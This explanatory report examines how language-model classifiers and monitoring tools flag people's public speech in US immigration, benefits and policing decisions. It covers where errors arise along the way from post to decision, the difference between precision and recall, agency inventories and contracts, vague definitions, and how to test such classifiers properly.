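# Error rates and appeal rights when language models flag speech for immigration, benefits and policing decisions

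## How a post becomes a flag against a person

Immigration, benefits and police authorities look at what people write in public when they decide whom to admit, pay or investigate. Software often does the first sorting, and the newest kind uses large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agency can give a model a text and a written definition, for instance of a threat, and use it to check whether the text fits. A model used this way is a language-model classifier. A flag is an output indicating that a text or a person fits the definition and that somebody should look or act.

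A flag deprives a person of nothing until an official relies on it to make a punitive decision, meaning a state decision that deprives someone of something, such as a visa, a benefit or their liberty, because of what they said. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that working state surveillance systems already use text classification. *How tech powers immigration enforcement* (Stewart, Du and Turner Lee, 2025) describes a US programme that uses AI to monitor the public speech of foreign nationals and revoke visas.

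In an invented case, a foreign student has 500 public social media posts, nearly all about football, food and coursework. In one she writes, "Three weeks and still no transcript. I'm going to blow up the registrar's office. Forty emails a day until someone answers." Anyone who reads the whole post can see that she means to flood the office with emails. Seven steps determine whether the official deciding her visa sees the whole post, and each can add an error.

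### From the post to the decision

The agency or its contractor starts by collecting posts. It can ask applicants for their account names, copy public pages, or gather posts that match a search. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that rules on residence and citizenship applications, ran pilots of this kind from December 2015. One commercial tool filtered social media by key words and location, according to heavily redacted papers released by USCIS (2020). The typical error at this stage is losing context. If the system stores only the sentence with "blow up" in it, it loses the mention of emails, and no later step will restore it unless somebody goes back to the page.

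Someone must then tie the account to a person. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, describes a pilot in which an automated tool sometimes found accounts that did not match the applicants. Officers had to check the results by hand, and USCIS had never set a level of match confidence that would count as success. Language models have since made matching much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. It named the right person for 226 users and the wrong person for 25, and abstained on nearly all the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. About one identification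 in ten was wrong, even though these users had publicly linked their real identities, which makes them easier to identify than most. A mismatch puts a stranger's words into the student's file, and even a perfect classifier applied afterward would only make that evidence seem more reliable.

If the post is a video, software has to turn it into text, and if it is in another language, a person or program usually has to translate it. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cite research showing that "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can come across as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. A transcript doesn't record tone, so if the student had laughed while saying her line on camera, the laugh would be lost. Translation can also remove ambiguity. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, give the example of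 a Greek word that can mean "sister" or "nun", or be a slur for a gay man. The classifier receives only the meaning the translator chooses.

The classifier comes in only at this stage. Its typical mistake is to take a word in the wrong sense. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), the model Gemma 2 was used for the easy task of identifying tweets about immigration, and it tagged one in which somebody reminisced about photographing the annual migration of birds. "Blow up" can be misread in the same way.

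Five hundred separate answers are too many for an official to read, so the system condenses them. It may combine them into a score for the person; one of the USCIS pilots used scores from a commercial application to select cases for manual review. Or a model may write a summary, as Kath and colleagues describe models doing for human moderators on online platforms. If a single flag among 500 posts is enough to flag the person, every further post adds another chance of a mistake. Averaging over all 500 would keep the student's joke from having much effect on the score, but it would do the same for a single real threat. A summary such as "User threatened to blow up a university office" leaves out the emails and looks like a finding of fact.

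An analyst reviews the flag next and can clear the student in seconds if the original post is on the screen. An analyst who sees only a score or a summary has nothing independent to check the machine's output against. Automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept such output when they should not, then makes a wrong flag more likely to go uncorrected.

An official makes the final decision and must apply a legal test, which is rarely the same as the classifier's. The classifier can show at most that some words fit a description of a threat. The legal test may depend on whether the student meant them, or whether they fall under a particular ground for revoking a visa. An official who treats the flag as proof that the legal test is met adds a final error to the process.

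### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

A keyword list is the oldest tool for the classification step. It flags every post that contains a listed word, and anyone can see which word caused the flag. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examines how to track the American overdose crisis through public posts. One of the words it covers is "smack", which is slang for heroin. A 1% sample of all tweets from September 2022 held 5,895 unique tweets with that word, and only 28 were about opioids. Given the same tweets, the language model GPT-5 marked 30 as opioid-related; the human labeller agreed on 25 and was unsure about the other five. On a separate set of tweets that had not been filtered by keyword, four of six published lists had a higher share of correct flags than any of the models. But the best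 list found only 39% of the relevant tweets, while the models found 69% to 97%.

The trained classifier came later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of example texts under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the differently labeled texts apart. It never receives the policy, so if the policy changes, someone has to retrain the classifier, often on new labels. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes the same rigidity, since what such a system detects depends on the labels and texts it learned from.

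A language-model classifier works directly from the definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and the content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named this approach; the prompt is the text of instructions the model receives. Editing the prompt gives the system a new target. An agency that has been searching for threats of violence could rewrite one paragraph and search next week for "hostile attitudes" toward the government, a phrase that Stewart and colleagues quote from a State Department cable on student visas.

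This convenience has drawbacks. Palla and colleagues warn that the system is hard to audit because changes to a prompt are hard to track. They also point out that the policy now goes to the model without a labelled dataset in between. Developers of a trained classifier had labelled texts and could hold some back to measure errors, whereas an agency using a prompt can switch its system on before anybody has labelled anything. The wording of the prompt can also have effects that its author didn't intend. Palla and colleagues report that using bullet points instead of paragraphs can change the output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) makes the same point about minor rewording that leaves a policy's content unchanged. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), adding a definition to the prompt changed how many hateful texts the models missed and how many harmless ones they flagged.

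The newer tool is also not always more accurate. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its model. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a small trained classifier scored 0.83 out of 1 on German climate news, while Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from 2025, scored 0.78. Where the two disagreed, the trained classifier was correct about twice as often.

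For a caseworker, the clearest difference is that a language model can give reasons in prose. A word list returns a word and a trained classifier returns a number, but a language model can write a paragraph on why the student's post is a threat. Some don't, such as the "System One" models that Mazzoni and Failla tested, which accept written rules but return only a choice, a probability or a score. A written explanation is useful because the student can answer it, but it is weak evidence that the flag is right. Liartis and colleagues had people rate the explanations their system gave for its flags. For Greek texts, where the system flagged too much, the explanations from its stronger model averaged 4.1 out of 5 for fluency and 3.4 for content, and raters remarked that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. A model's stated confidence may be no better as evidence. In the German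 study, the language model's confidence averaged above 0.93, but more than a fifth of its answers were wrong.

The reasons a model gives may not show what produced its answer. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four current models sentences that were identical except for the group they named. All four scored above 0.95 on a measure that averages success on hateful and on harmless sentences. Yet two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, and the stated reasons changed with the group. In those reasons, "like you" meant "a specific individual" when the sentence was about women and a whole group when it was about trans people. Wang and Song treat such reasons as a statement of the standard a model applies, and caution that they often differ from what goes on inside it. An official can likewise treat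 them as a claim to check against the post.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose an agency runs a classifier for threats over 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 really are threats.

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 correct flags | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 855 correct passes | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, like the student's joke. A false negative is a threat that it lets through. Three rates follow from the table, and people often confuse them:

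- The false positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of all threats that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 125, or 64%.

An official who receives a flag needs to know the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the table, 36 of every 100 flags are wrong, although the classifier flags only 5% of harmless posts. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all screened posts that fit the definition. The table's base rate is one in ten, and precision is lower where real threats are rarer.

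Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5% in this example, but it is not very informative. Google advises developers to avoid it where one class is much larger than the other. For instance, a program that labeled every "smack" tweet "not about opioids" would be 99.5% accurate but would find none of the tweets that are about opioids.

Many classifiers give each post a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a post is flagged. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives but more missed threats. Choosing the threshold requires judging which error is worse, and the software's developers cannot settle that for the agency.

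Any such table depends on reference labels, the human judgements that the classifier's answers are scored against, and these can be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues found a tweet that all four of their models had marked as opioid-related, contrary to the human label, and on a closer look the models were probably right. The error rate also depends on whether the table counts posts or people. The classifier correctly passed 499 of the student's posts and wrongly flagged one, which is a low error rate by posts, but she counts as a false positive if one flag is enough to flag a person.

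### How a wrong flag differs from a wrong removal

Much of the research on these classifiers comes from content moderation, in which a company decides what may stay on its platform. When the company makes a mistake, the user loses a post or perhaps an account. That can hurt, and Liartis and colleagues note that many users never get an explanation. But the company can restore the post, and the user can usually speak somewhere else.

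Two cases in Rubin (2025), *How AI Is Reshaping U.S. Immigration Enforcement*, show how much a person can lose when officials act on speech, however that speech reached them. The authorities held a Columbia University graduate student with permanent residence in a Louisiana immigration jail over his activism, and a doctoral student fled the country after immigration officers came looking for her. Rubin leaves open whether software had picked out either student.

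Missing a real threat also does more harm here than on a platform, which is the best argument for a low threshold. According to DHS OIG, the USCIS pilots began in the same month as the 2015 San Bernardino terrorist attack, after which 25 senators asked the department to expand its social media checks. An agency with that history will want high recall. Carpenter and colleagues also preferred recall to precision, because a person would review the results and they aimed to follow a trend across a population. But they "strongly oppose" using language models to profile or criminalise individuals who seem to be using opioids, and they add that no method can establish opioid use from posts alone, since anything a person writes online may be untrue.

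The damage is also harder to undo. If the student wins her visa back after four months, she has still lost the term, and perhaps her room and her funding. Stewart and colleagues point out that agencies can keep data such as the flag indefinitely, so unless somebody corrects every copy, the next officer to open her file may find the words "threatened to blow up a university office" and no mention of emails.

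## Finding out which systems are in use and what the model does in them

If the student who joked about the registrar's office loses her visa, her lawyer will first want to know whether a model flagged the post, a classmate reported it, or an officer found it by searching her name online. Error rates matter only if a model was involved. Even then, the lawyer needs to know what the model did, because officials can use "AI" to mean software at any step from collecting posts to summarising them.

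US federal agencies publish privacy impact assessments and inventories of their AI uses. Many of their contracts are also public, and records requests and lawsuits occasionally make internal documents public. These documents weren't written to tell a lawyer which systems are in use and what the model does in them, so it helps to know what each type tends to leave out.

### Catch and Revoke

The best-known programme, "Catch and Revoke", became public in March 2025, when senior State Department officials described it to reporters. It would cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it included "AI-assisted reviews" of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for terrorist sympathies expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A post that seemed to endorse the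 attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revocation. One official defended the use of AI by arguing that a department serious about national security would be negligent to ignore public information about visa applicants.

The Axios report doesn't name a product or a model, define "pro-Hamas", or explain who reads a post after the software flags it. Three weeks later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to discuss how his department identifies people, "because obviously we're looking for more people". The remark appears in the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) of UAW, CWA and AFT, three trade unions suing over the monitoring of their foreign members.

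Axios reports that officials checked the records of 100,000 people in the student visa database to see whether anyone had lost a visa after an arrest or a suspension from school, and found no such case. The unions' complaint mentions that figure in the same sentence as the AI-assisted reviews, but it isn't evidence that software read 100,000 people's posts.

Peter Hatch, the head of intelligence at Homeland Security Investigations, gave a much fuller account of how officials found their targets when he testified in July 2025 at the trial of *AAUP v. Rubio*. His office is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. Associations of academics brought the case, and the judge later held that the government had an unconstitutional policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian protest.

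The process began when Hatch's superiors told him to review the roughly 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that profiles students and academics it accuses of hatred towards Israel, Jews or the United States. Other names came from a second activist group and from senior officials. Hatch then pulled analysts out of counterterrorism, cyber and other units to form a "Tiger Team", which searched social media, news articles and other public sources for each name. The team wrote reports on about 200 people, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the academics. Another office in the agency forwarded some of these reports to the State Department, which decided whether to revoke a visa or declare the person deportable.

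So in the best-documented cases, including those of Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk, the known process relied on lists of names and searches by human analysts. The evidence in the unions' complaint is consistent with this, although the unions argue that AI drives the programme. They cite sworn testimony about analysts when they describe the Tiger Team, but press reports, contracts and sellers' brochures when they discuss AI.

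Other critics have claimed more than the evidence supports. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, calls Khalil's case an early test of an AI-enabled initiative that scrapes social media. But the analysts' report on Khalil relied on news articles, social media posts and a Canary Mission profile, all of which can be found without a model. EFF, a digital rights group, opposes the programme but was more careful, acknowledging that the programme's full scope "remains unclear".

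None of this rules out a model. The analysts' search tools may have contained one, and the State Department ran its own searches. NBC News also reported in April 2025 that a Homeland Security task force was using data tools to go through the social media histories of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students. The testimony dealt mostly with the spring of 2025, so the Tiger Team's methods are weak evidence about how officials found someone whose visa they revoked a year later.

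The government's court papers don't settle the matter either. Clayton and Jude (2026) argue in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, which responds to an earlier version of the unions' complaint, that the unions have no standing and the court has no jurisdiction. A court takes plausible allegations as true at this stage, so the government did not need to confirm or deny using AI. The government states in a footnote that it does not admit an allegation by repeating it, so a description of the programme in a government brief may be the unions' version of it.

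The brief does set out the government's position on what a post can prove. Clayton and Jude quote a State Department cable of March 2025, which says that social media posts "may open lines of inquiry" about an applicant. Consular officers may revoke a current visa only on "particularized information" that the person is ineligible under a specific provision, and suspicion isn't enough. On that reading, a flag is a lead that someone has to follow up. However, the limit applies to consular officers, and the department's manual, which the unions quote, allows the department itself to revoke a visa when it suspects ineligibility.

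A second cable, from June 2025, told consular officers to look for "hostile attitudes" in the whole online presence of every student applicant, using "any appropriate search engines or other online resources" and whatever databases their section had. An officer can do this by hand, so a refusal based on an "online presence review" doesn't show that a model was used.

### The Homeland Security inventory

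Federal agencies must publish lists of the AI systems they use, and the Department of Homeland Security released its latest on 28 January 2026. It has 238 entries, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reported 83 uses. ICE reported 51, nearly twice as many as the year before.

Many of these systems have nothing to do with speech. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts at least 23 that involve face recognition or similar techniques, one of which only checks whether an applicant's photo is good enough for a work permit. A reviewer therefore has to read the individual entries.

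The clearest case of a language model reading what people write is the entry on tips sent to ICE. Hendrix reports that ICE uses technology from the data company Palantir, with commercially available large language models, to review, categorise and translate incoming tips faster. But the model reads the account of the person who sent the tip. If the student's flatmate writes that she "threatened to blow up the university", the model gets his version without the forty emails. If the flatmate was also repeating something he had heard, an agent who receives the tip with a label such as "threat" has to check for errors by two people as well as by the model.

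A CBP entry covers social media searches using NexusXplore. CBP says the product's AI detects and translates text, recognises objects and images, and offers analysts "possible matches to manually review". Of the seven steps from post to decision, these functions cover translation and matching. The entry describes no model that judges whether a post is hostile. It does mention using the results to look for "additional derogatory information" about a person, so an analyst makes that judgement, partly from a machine translation. CBP also says it does not use the output "solely" for action or decisions, which leaves open how much weight the output carries.

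The department also rates each use in the inventory. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety, and federal rules impose extra duties on systems with that rating. The department rated 55 uses high-impact and 134 not high-impact. The remaining 49 were presumed high-impact, but the department decided that they weren't. It therefore removed almost half of the 104 uses that were either rated or presumed high-impact from the category.

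One of those 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract addresses from records and warrants. The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide and reported that the tool shows officers a map of potential deportation targets. The department says it gave ELITE the lower rating because the outputs are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. Every investigation starts with some kind of search, so this reasoning is reasonable if an officer then reads the original records and decides for herself. But almost any tool for picking people out could get the lower rating on these grounds, because an officer always acts after the tool does. Whether the rating is justified depends on what that officer actually does, and an inventory entry is not evidence of that.

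Evidence should appear in the risk management fields, which cover topics such as impact assessments and monitoring. Hendrix found that these fields appear to be more than 80% empty across all entries. Neither Hendrix nor Nextgov reports an accuracy figure for the tip sorting or for NexusXplore.

A system may be in use even if the public inventory doesn't list it. Mackler describes internal records, obtained through a lawsuit by immigrant rights groups, which show that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. For CBP, the internal records showed about 75 systems, 62 of them active, and its public page has since listed roughly 60. Nextgov reports that in February 2025 the department's inspector general found that the department had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition. Someone reviewing a decision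 from 2024 should therefore not treat that year's list as complete.

Some of the inventory's gaps are by design. It covers only unclassified and "non-sensitive" uses, and the department decides what counts as sensitive. The department lists commercial tools for office work separately, and it has had an internal chatbot since December 2024. If an officer pasted the student's 500 posts into a chatbot and asked for a summary, a language model would have shaped her case, but her lawyer could not tell that from a general entry for an office assistant. Catch and Revoke is a State Department programme, so the Homeland Security inventory would not show which model the programme uses.

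### Contracts for social media monitoring

Contracts help where inventories give little detail, because they show which agency bought which product, when and for how much. UAW, CWA and AFT collected several from procurement records. The table lists these with descriptions of what each product can do, most of which come from the company selling it.

| Product | Contracts on record | What the seller or the buyer says it does |
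|---|---|---|
| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE, $4.2 million (2023); also CBP and airport security | Tracks "sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts; detects keywords, logos and images to rate risk |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | State Department; Homeland Security lists it as in use but shows no current contract | Identifies "potential threats"; keeps searching for new posts about a person |
| Tangles (Penlink) | ICE, $2.3 million (2025) | Detects potential threats and illicit activity automatically |
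| Dataminr | State Department, $2.8 million (2025); also Homeland Security | Searches, collects and analyses public information across platforms |
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State Department, $48,500 (2025); ICE, $90,354 (2025) | Searches social networks, forums and chat rooms |
| Skopenow | State Department, $513,251 (2021) | Produces a report on a person, picking out posts by keyword |

The entries in the middle column are documented, but most of those in the right-hand column come from advertising. A licence doesn't show which features an agency has switched on, whose accounts it searches, or what happens to the results. The unions recognise this, alleging that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies to look for disfavoured views.

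"Sentiment and emotion" has attracted the most attention. Mackler cites reports, based on internal documents, that CBP scans online content for both to generate leads. Sentiment analysis usually sorts text by tone into positive, negative and neutral. The student's post about her transcript is negative, and so is a furious review of a phone company. An official can't establish from a "negative sentiment" result whether somebody threatens a building or opposes a government.

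The records also leave the type of software unclear. "AI-powered" can describe a keyword list with some image recognition, a trained classifier or a large language model, and these make different mistakes. Of the systems covered so far that process what people write, only ICE's tip-sorting system has a description that mentions large language models. To find out which type a product in the table uses, a reviewer has to ask the agency or the seller.

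A newer contract shows how a seller's figure can become the basis for other people's claims. In September 2025 the government published a five-year, $5.7 million deal giving ICE licences for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform, through the reseller Carahsoft. According to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*, the company advertises in a pamphlet that the platform analyses more than eight billion posts a day and provides "curated detection feeds". The company says this helps law enforcement detect threats and respond faster. Mackler compares the eight billion figure with ICE's plan to hire nearly 30 contractors to watch social media around the clock, and concludes that they cannot meaningfully review that many posts.

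The seller claims that eight billion posts go into the platform, but the contractors would see only the posts that come out in its feeds. The important figures are how many posts reach a person each day and what share of them are real threats. Neither the contract nor the pamphlet, as Jacobin describes them, gives either figure.

ICE also made a claim about scale when it justified a purchase from Penlink, writing that the company's tools extract intelligence "that would not be feasible through manual searches alone". The unions cite this to support their allegation that the government can process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders. The passage they quote is about finding patterns and linking subjects. It supports the general point that software lets ICE do more than its staff could by hand, but it contains no figure near 55 million and no information on how often the links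 are wrong. The unions' long account of these products includes no accuracy figure for any of them.

ICE's plans for the contractors suggest where this is heading. In October 2025 it asked companies how they would staff two teams that search social media and other sources and build files on people for enforcement, and how they would "utilize artificial intelligence" in the work. Because this was a request for information and not a contract, it is evidence of an intention at most.

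### Immigration benefits

People applying for immigration benefits, such as asylum, a work permit or citizenship, submit text directly to the government. USCIS, which decides these applications, has a tool called Asylum Text Analytics that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. The Department of Homeland Security has said the tool is meant to find fraud by plagiarism, by scanning the written accounts in applications for language that recurs from one to another. Mackler adds that it also monitors, as a network, the lawyers and others who prepare applications.

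The purpose is legitimate, since a preparer who sells the same invented story to fifty clients harms everyone with a real claim. But recurring language also has innocent causes. People who fled the same attack may describe the same events, and a translator who works for many of them may reuse the same phrases. The flag shows only that texts are similar, and somebody has to find out why.

Mackler reports that, according to USCIS training materials, applicants are not told when the tool has flagged their case, and officers need special authorisation to raise its findings in an interview. An agency might well fear that disclosure would teach fraudsters to reword their accounts. But without it, an honest applicant can go through an interview without learning that she should explain why her account resembles someone else's.

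Asylum Text Analytics also shows the limits of privacy assessments. A 2002 law requires federal agencies to analyse how a new system collects, uses and shares personal data before it goes live. Internal records show that USCIS extended the tool to the whole country before anyone had approved its assessment, so a lawyer looking for an approved assessment at that time would have found none. The law concerns data handling, so an agency could complete the assessment properly without measuring how often the tool flags honest applications. Mackler gives no error rate for the tool.

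USCIS also checks applicants' social media, with the stated aim of finding risks to national security and public safety. It counts support for "anti-American" or antisemitic activity against an applicant. The agency reported 12,502 checks in the 2025 fiscal year, but that figure doesn't show how many turned anything up, how many applicants lost a benefit as a result, or whether a model or an officer read the posts. The number of checks could grow a great deal, because a plan approved in February 2026 requires applicants to list every social media account they have used in the past five years, and the government expects about 3.5 million people to respond.

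### Police and prisons

Federal inventories don't cover city police, county jails or the state offices that pay welfare benefits. If one of these runs a person's words through a language model, the evidence will be in a local contract, a reply to a records request, or the case file.

For AI monitoring of prison phone calls, the main account comes from the seller and describes what the product is for. Securus Technologies provides phone services to American prisons and jails. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the company had trained AI models on recorded calls, including seven years of calls from Texas prisons. He said it was piloting them on prisoners' calls, texts and emails to detect crimes being planned. Before giving weight to a flag from such a model, a parole board would need to know whether the prison uses the product, whether the model worked from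 a transcript, and how many harmless calls it flags.

Online threats against officials are a similar case. ICE has paid private contractors millions to identify accounts they considered a threat to the agency, then used subpoenas to make social media companies reveal who runs them, according to August 2026 Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Agencies have good reason to look for real threats to their staff. Reddit objected to one such demand, arguing that its users' speech was constitutionally protected. No charges have been filed in the cases where the government turned to grand jury subpoenas. The summary doesn't include how the contractors chose the accounts. A user who learns of a subpoena from the platform can ask which post led to it, and then who or what selected that post.

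## Defining the speech to be flagged and testing the classifier

Suppose the student's lawyer learns that a language model flagged her post. How much weight the flag deserves depends on what the agency told the model to look for and how often the model flags harmless posts under that instruction. The instruction comes first because testers need it to determine what counts as a mistake.

### Terms that people can label alike

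A usable definition leads two trained readers to the same answer on the same post. Researchers check this by having people label texts separately and measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On both, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Coders agree more on whether a post is about immigration than on its attitude toward immigrants. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, two coders reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether a tweet was about immigration. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label German TikTok comments. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and 0.43 to 0.49 on whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

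Most of the terms that governments use concern attitude. A drafter could narrow three of the four below to something the words themselves do:

| Term | Where it appears | What readers could disagree about | A narrower label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Potential threats" | Sales material for monitoring tools | Whether the writer means it literally | States an intention to injure people or damage property, taking the post as a whole |
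| "Pro-Hamas" | Press accounts of Catch and Revoke | Whether sympathy for Palestinians or criticism of Israel counts | Praises a named attack, or urges others to join or fund a named group |
| "Anti-American" | USCIS checks on applicants | Whether the target is a people, a government or a policy | Calls for violence against Americans |
| "Hostile attitudes" | State Department cable of June 2025 | How angry, mocking or critical a remark must be | None, because an attitude is a state of mind and a post is only evidence of it |

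Agencies have a reason to prefer loose terms, because people who support violence often hint at it, and a model that flags only open praise of an attack will miss the hints. But under a loose term, what counts depends on the officer or model, and applicants can't know in advance what will be flagged.

The British government defines extremism at length, but the definition still leaves much open to interpretation. It covers promoting an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for others to do either. To apply the last part, a reader has to judge what the writer wants other people to feel free to do.

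In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) used language models to apply this definition and two by scholars to 200,000 documents from a collection used to train AI. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the British definition, 205 under one scholar's and 301 under the other's, and GPT-4o mini rechecked the flags. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read ten confirmed texts per definition and judged five, three and two of them extremist. The other 20 included hate speech without an extremist narrative, news reports about terrorism, and a text that opposed extremism. Ten texts per definition are too few to rank the definitions, but the specialist agreed with the two models on only ten of the 30 texts.

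A definition can also count a political opinion as abuse. Hakimi and colleagues set out to detect hostility towards immigrants as a group, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. Yet the guidelines they gave to both people and models list demands for stricter borders, along with stereotypes and xenophobic language, as ways of portraying immigrants negatively. The guidelines are also inconsistent, because the question mentions stricter borders but the line explaining when to answer yes leaves them out. A shorter prompt they tested for comparison counts "calls for stricter borders" and "deportation advocacy" as anti-immigrant.

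The independent expert who rechecked some of the labels used a narrower definition than the written one. The expert marked several comments as not anti-immigrant because they showed a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". A model that followed the written definition could flag the same comments, and the researchers would count that as the model's error. In a study of party accounts, this makes a statistic less accurate. In a visa file, the same label could record support for border controls, a position that elected parties hold, as hostility to a group of people.

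Whether flagging the student's post counts as an error depends on the definition the agency chooses. If the agency tells its model to flag any post that "expresses hostility towards an institution", flagging hers is correct, because she is angry with the registrar's office and plans to pester it. The flag would also improve the model's test results. Under the narrower label for threats in the table, the same flag is a false positive, because the forty emails explain what she means by "blow up". No error rate would show that she had done nothing worse than complain, so somebody has to approve the definition before anybody measures how well the model applies it.

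### How to run the test

The agency should start by drawing posts at random from the population it means to screen, because results from other texts may not carry over. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on several sets of English texts. Its score, which averages success on hateful and harmless texts, was 0.98 out of 1 on short examples that researchers had written to probe classifiers, but 0.78 on real posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network.

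The share of real threats also differs between platforms. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), coders marked 158 of 10,093 posts from Parler as violent, but only 12 of 9,973 from Reddit. A random sample therefore measures false positives well, since nearly every post is harmless, but contains too few threats to measure recall well. At Reddit's rate, an agency would have to label about 83,000 posts to find 100 violent ones. It can instead oversample posts that are likely to be threats, provided it corrects for the oversampling when it computes the rates.

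Several trained people should then label each post without seeing the model's answer. Low agreement may result from how the question is framed. When Hakimi and colleagues asked ten people whether a comment was anti-immigrant, agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.175. They then asked a new group separately about the topic and the portrayal, and agreement was much higher, though still only moderate. The agency should report agreement for each topic and keep the posts on which labellers disagreed. Paschalides and colleagues left out posts on which no label had a majority, a common practice in research that removes the cases an official would find hardest.

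Next, the agency has to freeze the model, the prompt and the threshold before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise it can keep adjusting them until the errors in this sample disappear, and the test will no longer predict errors on new posts. In one experiment, Paschalides and colleagues chose a threshold using 200 separate labelled texts, froze it, and then ran the test.

The results should include the false positive rate and recall, each with a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed counts.

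Readers also have to check the denominator of a reported rate. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) examines 200 conversations that a model had flagged, finds seven of them harmless, and reports a false positive rate of 3.5%, with an interval from 1.42% to 7.07%. That figure is the share of flags that are wrong, so precision, as this report uses the term, was 96.5%. It doesn't measure the share of all harmless conversations that the model flagged.

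### How many posts a test needs

A seller might report that its classifier wrongly flagged none of 300 harmless posts. If the false positive rate is *p*, the chance of no wrong flags on *n* independent harmless posts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 posts and a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The seller's result therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. At 1%, the classifier would still wrongly flag about five of the student's 500 posts.

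By the rule of three, if a classifier wrongly flags none of *n* harmless posts, its false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1%, the agency needs to test about 3,000 harmless posts with no wrong flags. If the classifier wrongly flags one, the agency needs about 4,750 posts in total.

Even a good classifier can fail this test by chance. One that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless posts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 posts. An agency that wants to show an error rate of no more than 0.1% should plan for a larger sample unless it expects the true rate to be far lower. The posts should also come from many different people, because one person's posts repeat the same jokes and phrases, and the agency would learn little about anyone else from 3,000 posts by six people.

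Cost is a weak reason not to test the classifier against human judgements. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for about 8,150 human judgements of short comments. At that rate, three judgements on each of 3,000 posts would cost around $460. Having trained officers read whole threads would cost many times more, but ICE's licences for a single monitoring platform cost $5.7 million.

### What current models score

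The inventories and contracts that describe US government systems include no such test, so the nearest evidence comes from research on other tasks.

Paschalides and colleagues report some of the most recent figures for hate speech. Among posts from Twitter and Gab, GPT-6 Sol found 78% of the hateful ones, and 64% of its flags were correct. This implies that it flagged about 20% of the posts that people had judged not hateful. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts but flagged about 44% of the others. When the models could also answer "offensive", Sol still called 42% of merely offensive posts hateful. Two small classifiers trained on the same dataset's labels did slightly better than Sol at sorting posts into the three categories.

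Some of these errors may be disagreements about the definition. The dataset's creators never published their labelling instructions, so Paschalides and colleagues supplied a definition from an earlier study whose categories the dataset had adopted. They caution that an answer can follow the supplied definition and still conflict with the label. They didn't have a separate group of people label the same posts, so the figures don't show whether a human reader would have done better.

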